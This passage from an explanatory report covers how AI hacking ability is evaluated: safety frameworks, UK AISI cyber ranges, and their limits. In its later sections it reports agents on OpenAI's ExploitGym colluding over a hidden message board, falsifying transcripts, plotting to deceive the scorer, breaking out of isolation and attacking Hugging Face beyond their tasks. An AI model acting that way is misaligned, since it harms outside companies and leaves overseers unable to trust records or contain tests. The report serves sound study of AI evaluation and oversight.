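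Medical researchers already have several checklists. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and Bluethgen, 2026) added another in February 2026, based on expert consensus. Guidelines for clinical trials of AI have included the AI version among the details to report since 2020, yet Bin Tareaf and colleagues found no version specified for half of the trials they examined in the records they searched. A new checklist is therefore unlikely to achieve much unless editors enforce it. In September 2026, two years after o1 introduced a reasoning setting that authors could report, VERSIO-AI was still a proposal open for comment.

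Better reporting would help readers recognise tests of older models, but it wouldn't get newer models tested. To do that, Gringras and Salahshoor want research funders to pay for access to the best models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model partway through. This would keep a trial current, but the researchers would need enough patients on each model to tell whether the new one was responsible for any improvement in patients' results. Gabashvili recommends releasing results before peer review and publishing updates as numbered versions, as software developers do. Readers could then see which conclusions had held with each new model, if someone paid to repeat the tests.

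## Tests of hacking ability, from single puzzles to groups of agents

AI companies have to judge how dangerous a model is before they release it, so they cannot wait for journals. Since 2023 the largest companies have published safety frameworks for making that judgment. In a safety framework, a company names a kind of harm, sets a level of ability at which a model could plausibly cause it, and commits to precautions above that level. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published one, and all treat advanced hacking as a key risk.

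### From a threat model to a threshold

OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds for hacking ability, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes a bottleneck that limits attackers today, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI explained in August 2026 that a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target when given only a general goal.

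The precautions differ too. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The framework therefore treats High models as dangerous mainly once customers can use them.

To turn a threshold into a test, evaluators must choose a target, how well to protect it, and how much computation and help to give the model. OpenAI's wording doesn't specify most of this. It doesn't define how many systems count as "many", for instance, so evaluators can seldom use a test to prove that a model has crossed the line or that it hasn't. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, which it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level, and it tightened its precautions for that reason.

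Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. It sets formal thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research, but lists hacking only as an ability that needs more investigation. No hacking test result would therefore have automatically required stricter safeguards.

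### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework from late 2023 and kept only the top two of its four risk levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the changes were meant to sharpen the focus on specific risks and give clearer guidance on how to evaluate them. The Decoder reported that the revision also split the risks into two groups. Hacking went into the group with established safety procedures, while bypassing safety mechanisms was grouped with risks that OpenAI did not yet understand well and for which it was still developing threat models and tests.

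Anthropic issued seven versions of its policy between March 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic (2026) describes the changes up to May 2026, and none of the changes it lists concerns hacking. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic reworded its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match the threat model better. The biggest revision came in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy and introduced reports on the risk from all its deployed models. It did this after reviewing how its earlier assumptions had held up, including that governments would help with safeguards no single company could manage.

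An older change matters more for hacking tests. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, because rushed tests brought out less of a model's ability. The reason was sensible, but a model's hacking scores could change a great deal in six months.

OpenAI announced its next revision on 18 August 2026, after a group of its agents broke into another company's systems and early tests suggested that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that more capable models also make internal development and testing riskier. The company planned to combine its training and deployment safeguards in one framework.

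### From puzzles to simulated networks

For several years evaluators mostly used capture-the-flag puzzles, which human hackers also solve in competitions. The solver looks for a weakness in a small target system and proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data, called the flag. Evaluators who use these puzzles assume that a single model will work on a staged problem with a fixed budget of tokens and leave the rest of the test environment alone.

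The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests leading models before release, has tracked hacking ability since 2023. No model could complete its expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. OpenAI reported a faster rise on a capture-the-flag test, from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI then began to plan as if every new model could reach its High threshold for cybersecurity risk.

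Some testers had already given up on public puzzles. David Slater, a co-founder of the security-testing company Armadin, said the company had found them "totally saturated" and "useless" by the end of 2025, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. Armadin sells an alternative, so Slater had a commercial reason to say this. But AISI had reached a milder version of this view by February 2025, when Ghanem explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute was moving from public puzzles to simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, because the puzzles were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders' monitoring.

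Puzzles test skills one at a time, while an intruder in a company's network has to use dozens in sequence. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the attacker cannot retry any of them. A model with a 90% chance of completing each step has a 0.9³², or about 3%, chance of completing the attack. At 98% per step, that chance is about 52%. An evaluator who tested the steps separately would see a gain of eight percentage points, although the chance of a complete attack had risen about fifteenfold.

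AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Counting steps was useful because a simple pass rate would have scored Opus 4.6, which never finished, the same as models that had barely started.

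A success rate of three in ten can also understate the danger. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes five has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once. AISI allowed each attempt 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, so a larger token budget would probably have raised the success rate too. By May a newer version had succeeded in six of ten attempts and had also completed AISI's other range. The Decoder reported that the latest models had saturated the institute's test environment.

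### A hardened network with no planted route

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, helped review its security. Zero Energy had stronger protection and no deliberate way in, whereas The Last Ones contained a sequence of weaknesses that AISI had arranged for the attacker to find. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and was told only to take control of the research systems.

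AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's record as 12 successes in 12 runs, and *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives GPT-6 Astra's as 11 in 11 completed runs. A model with a 75% success rate would have only about a 3% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

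The five hours in those headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest time. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The median run used 73.1 million tokens. Under the 50-million-token limit that AISI used for expert puzzles, at least half of the successful runs would have been cut off and counted as failures.

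Tests of separate skills gave little indication of the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor. The table compares Zero Energy with results from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a laboratory that tests models for AI companies and governments.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular: separate network-attack tasks | 94% | 100% |
| Irregular: separate tasks on finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
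| Irregular: separate tasks on avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| AISI: Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% |

AISI also saw models form hypotheses about the systems they faced, design experiments to test those hypotheses and build their own tools, none of which it had seen on its earlier ranges. Part of the reason may be that the earlier ranges did not require it. If a designer has planted a route, a model can succeed by finding it, but on Zero Energy a model had to work out a route that nobody had planned.

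### Missing defenders and a setup error

Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no real users. It ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely partly on cloud services.

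The absence of defenders could matter a great deal on a long attack, because the risk of being caught compounds over many steps, as small gains in skill do. Suppose defenders have a 2% chance of catching the intruder at each of the 32 steps of The Last Ones. The intruder then goes unnoticed 52% of the time, and a success rate of six in ten falls to about 31%. With a 10% chance per step, it falls to about 2%. Repeated attempts would also help less, since a failed first attempt might alert the defenders. Nobody has published the true probabilities for these models, and an experienced attacker would try to keep them low. But Irregular's results for avoiding detection, unlike its other results, were far from perfect and hardly improved between the two models.

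A setup error made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended. The models could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so the results provide little evidence about whether they could have got in from outside. The error alone can't explain the successful runs, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time. Many real intruders also start with inside access, through a stolen password or a careless employee's laptop.

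AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable description of the models' ability, since a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the result. But the findings are not a floor for how often the models would succeed against real companies with working defences, which could be much less often.

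The models AISI tested also lacked the safeguards that customers face. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to bypass those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider would therefore find it harder than AISI did to use Astra's abilities, although some requests still got through.

Staged software flaws can also overstate a model's ability. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting flaws in software. It scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. In September 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen found that models did almost perfectly on a flaw its testers had planted, but all nine models scored zero on a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large piece of working software, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased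 Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*.

One flaw is a small test, and there is contrary evidence. AISI describes a real computing system in which a model found a five-step route from an ordinary user's account to other people's data, for less than £150 in tokens. Its engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The best models can evidently find some real weaknesses cheaply but miss others, and a score on staged flaws doesn't show which kind a particular company has.

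### Agents that attacked their own test

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must use a specified flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a flag. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI intended to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 communicated through a message board that one of them had set up on a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

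These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees carried out with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, because ExploitGym's developers had unintentionally assigned them flaws that nobody could exploit. Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But the agents believed that the scoring program would check their records for how they had obtained the flag, so they began looking for ways to deceive the program or tamper with the records.

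The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. METR thinks the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, and less to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents anticipated, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway.

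An evaluator who assumes that agents won't tamper with the test environment also trusts its records. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Impossible tasks also became a more serious problem. A broken task in METR's time-horizon suite makes a model look slightly less reliable, but broken tasks in ExploitGym gave hundreds of agents a common reason to attack the test.

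The agents also could not be treated as separate. One of them became a coordinator and, while active, sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that originated with the coordinator. Some agents took part in experiments that could make them fail their own task, because the results would help the others. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, so a test of one agent would have underestimated what the group could do.

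Cooperation also makes a test's results less statistically reliable, because agents that help one another produce correlated results. METR did not estimate the correlation, but if it averaged 0.1, the results of 1,200 agents would be about as informative as those of 10 independent ones, according to the formula behind Moody's diversity score. A token budget for each agent is also less meaningful, because one agent can use what hundreds of others have used their own tokens to discover.

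The investigation had limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though METR says the report notes every removal that mattered to the conclusions. METR also acknowledges that it considered whether its report would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

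Like OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had trouble containing their tests that summer. Their models reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Weak isolation could be a simpler explanation than an outdated framework, since OpenAI's agents might never have found one another if the shared service had kept its users apart. But evaluators at all four companies had relied on barriers that were adequate only for models that did not try to get past them.

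The break-in also exposed a gap in OpenAI's thresholds. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, but its framework required safeguards during development only for Critical models. The harm came from a test inside the company, not from a customer misusing the model. The break-in also involved bypassing safety mechanisms, a risk that OpenAI had said in 2025 it did not yet know how to evaluate.

In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run. It now requires stronger isolation and monitors every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute of the monitored work.

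### Whether evaluators were slow

AISI replaced its puzzles before they stopped working. It was already building ranges in February 2025, two months before any model completed an expert-level puzzle. In April 2026, when it reported the first success on The Last Ones, it warned that undefended ranges would soon stop distinguishing between the best models. AISI had the hardened range ready within eight months, and spent five of them building it.

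Models nonetheless solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that nobody had expected this until 2027. It would have been hard to choose a better level of difficulty in advance, because the range seemed too hard when GPT-5.6 Sol failed, but its successor's results showed that it was too easy. An evaluator could have avoided the problem only by preparing several harder ranges before knowing whether it would need them. Partial scores might give more warning, but they are difficult to design for a network with no planned route, because there is no list of steps to count.

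AISI was slower to add defenders. Ghanem had identified the lack of realistic monitoring as a weakness of puzzles in February 2025, and almost two years later Zero Energy still had nobody responding to alarms. For most of that time the omission was justifiable, because no model could finish an undefended network and adding defenders would only have lowered scores that were already close to zero. This justification stopped holding in April 2026, and by December the missing defenders had become the main reason that a perfect score was hard to interpret.

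The companies have less excuse for assuming agents would stay inside the test. METR mentions earlier incidents in OpenAI's training, as well as activity in late June that preceded the break-in. Slater told Axios that Armadin's agents tried to escape from their test environments. OpenAI changed its rules within about six weeks of the attack, but it had some of the evidence before the attack.

Meanwhile, real attacks have changed in ways that a harder range would not measure. As late as September 2026, officials had seen no increase in attacks to match the models' abilities. In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were using widely available hacking software, often with cheap open models, and none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The agency was concerned about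 their speed, persistence and low cost. OpenAI's Critical threshold describes new attacks on well-protected targets, and a model far below it could still be useful to these attackers.
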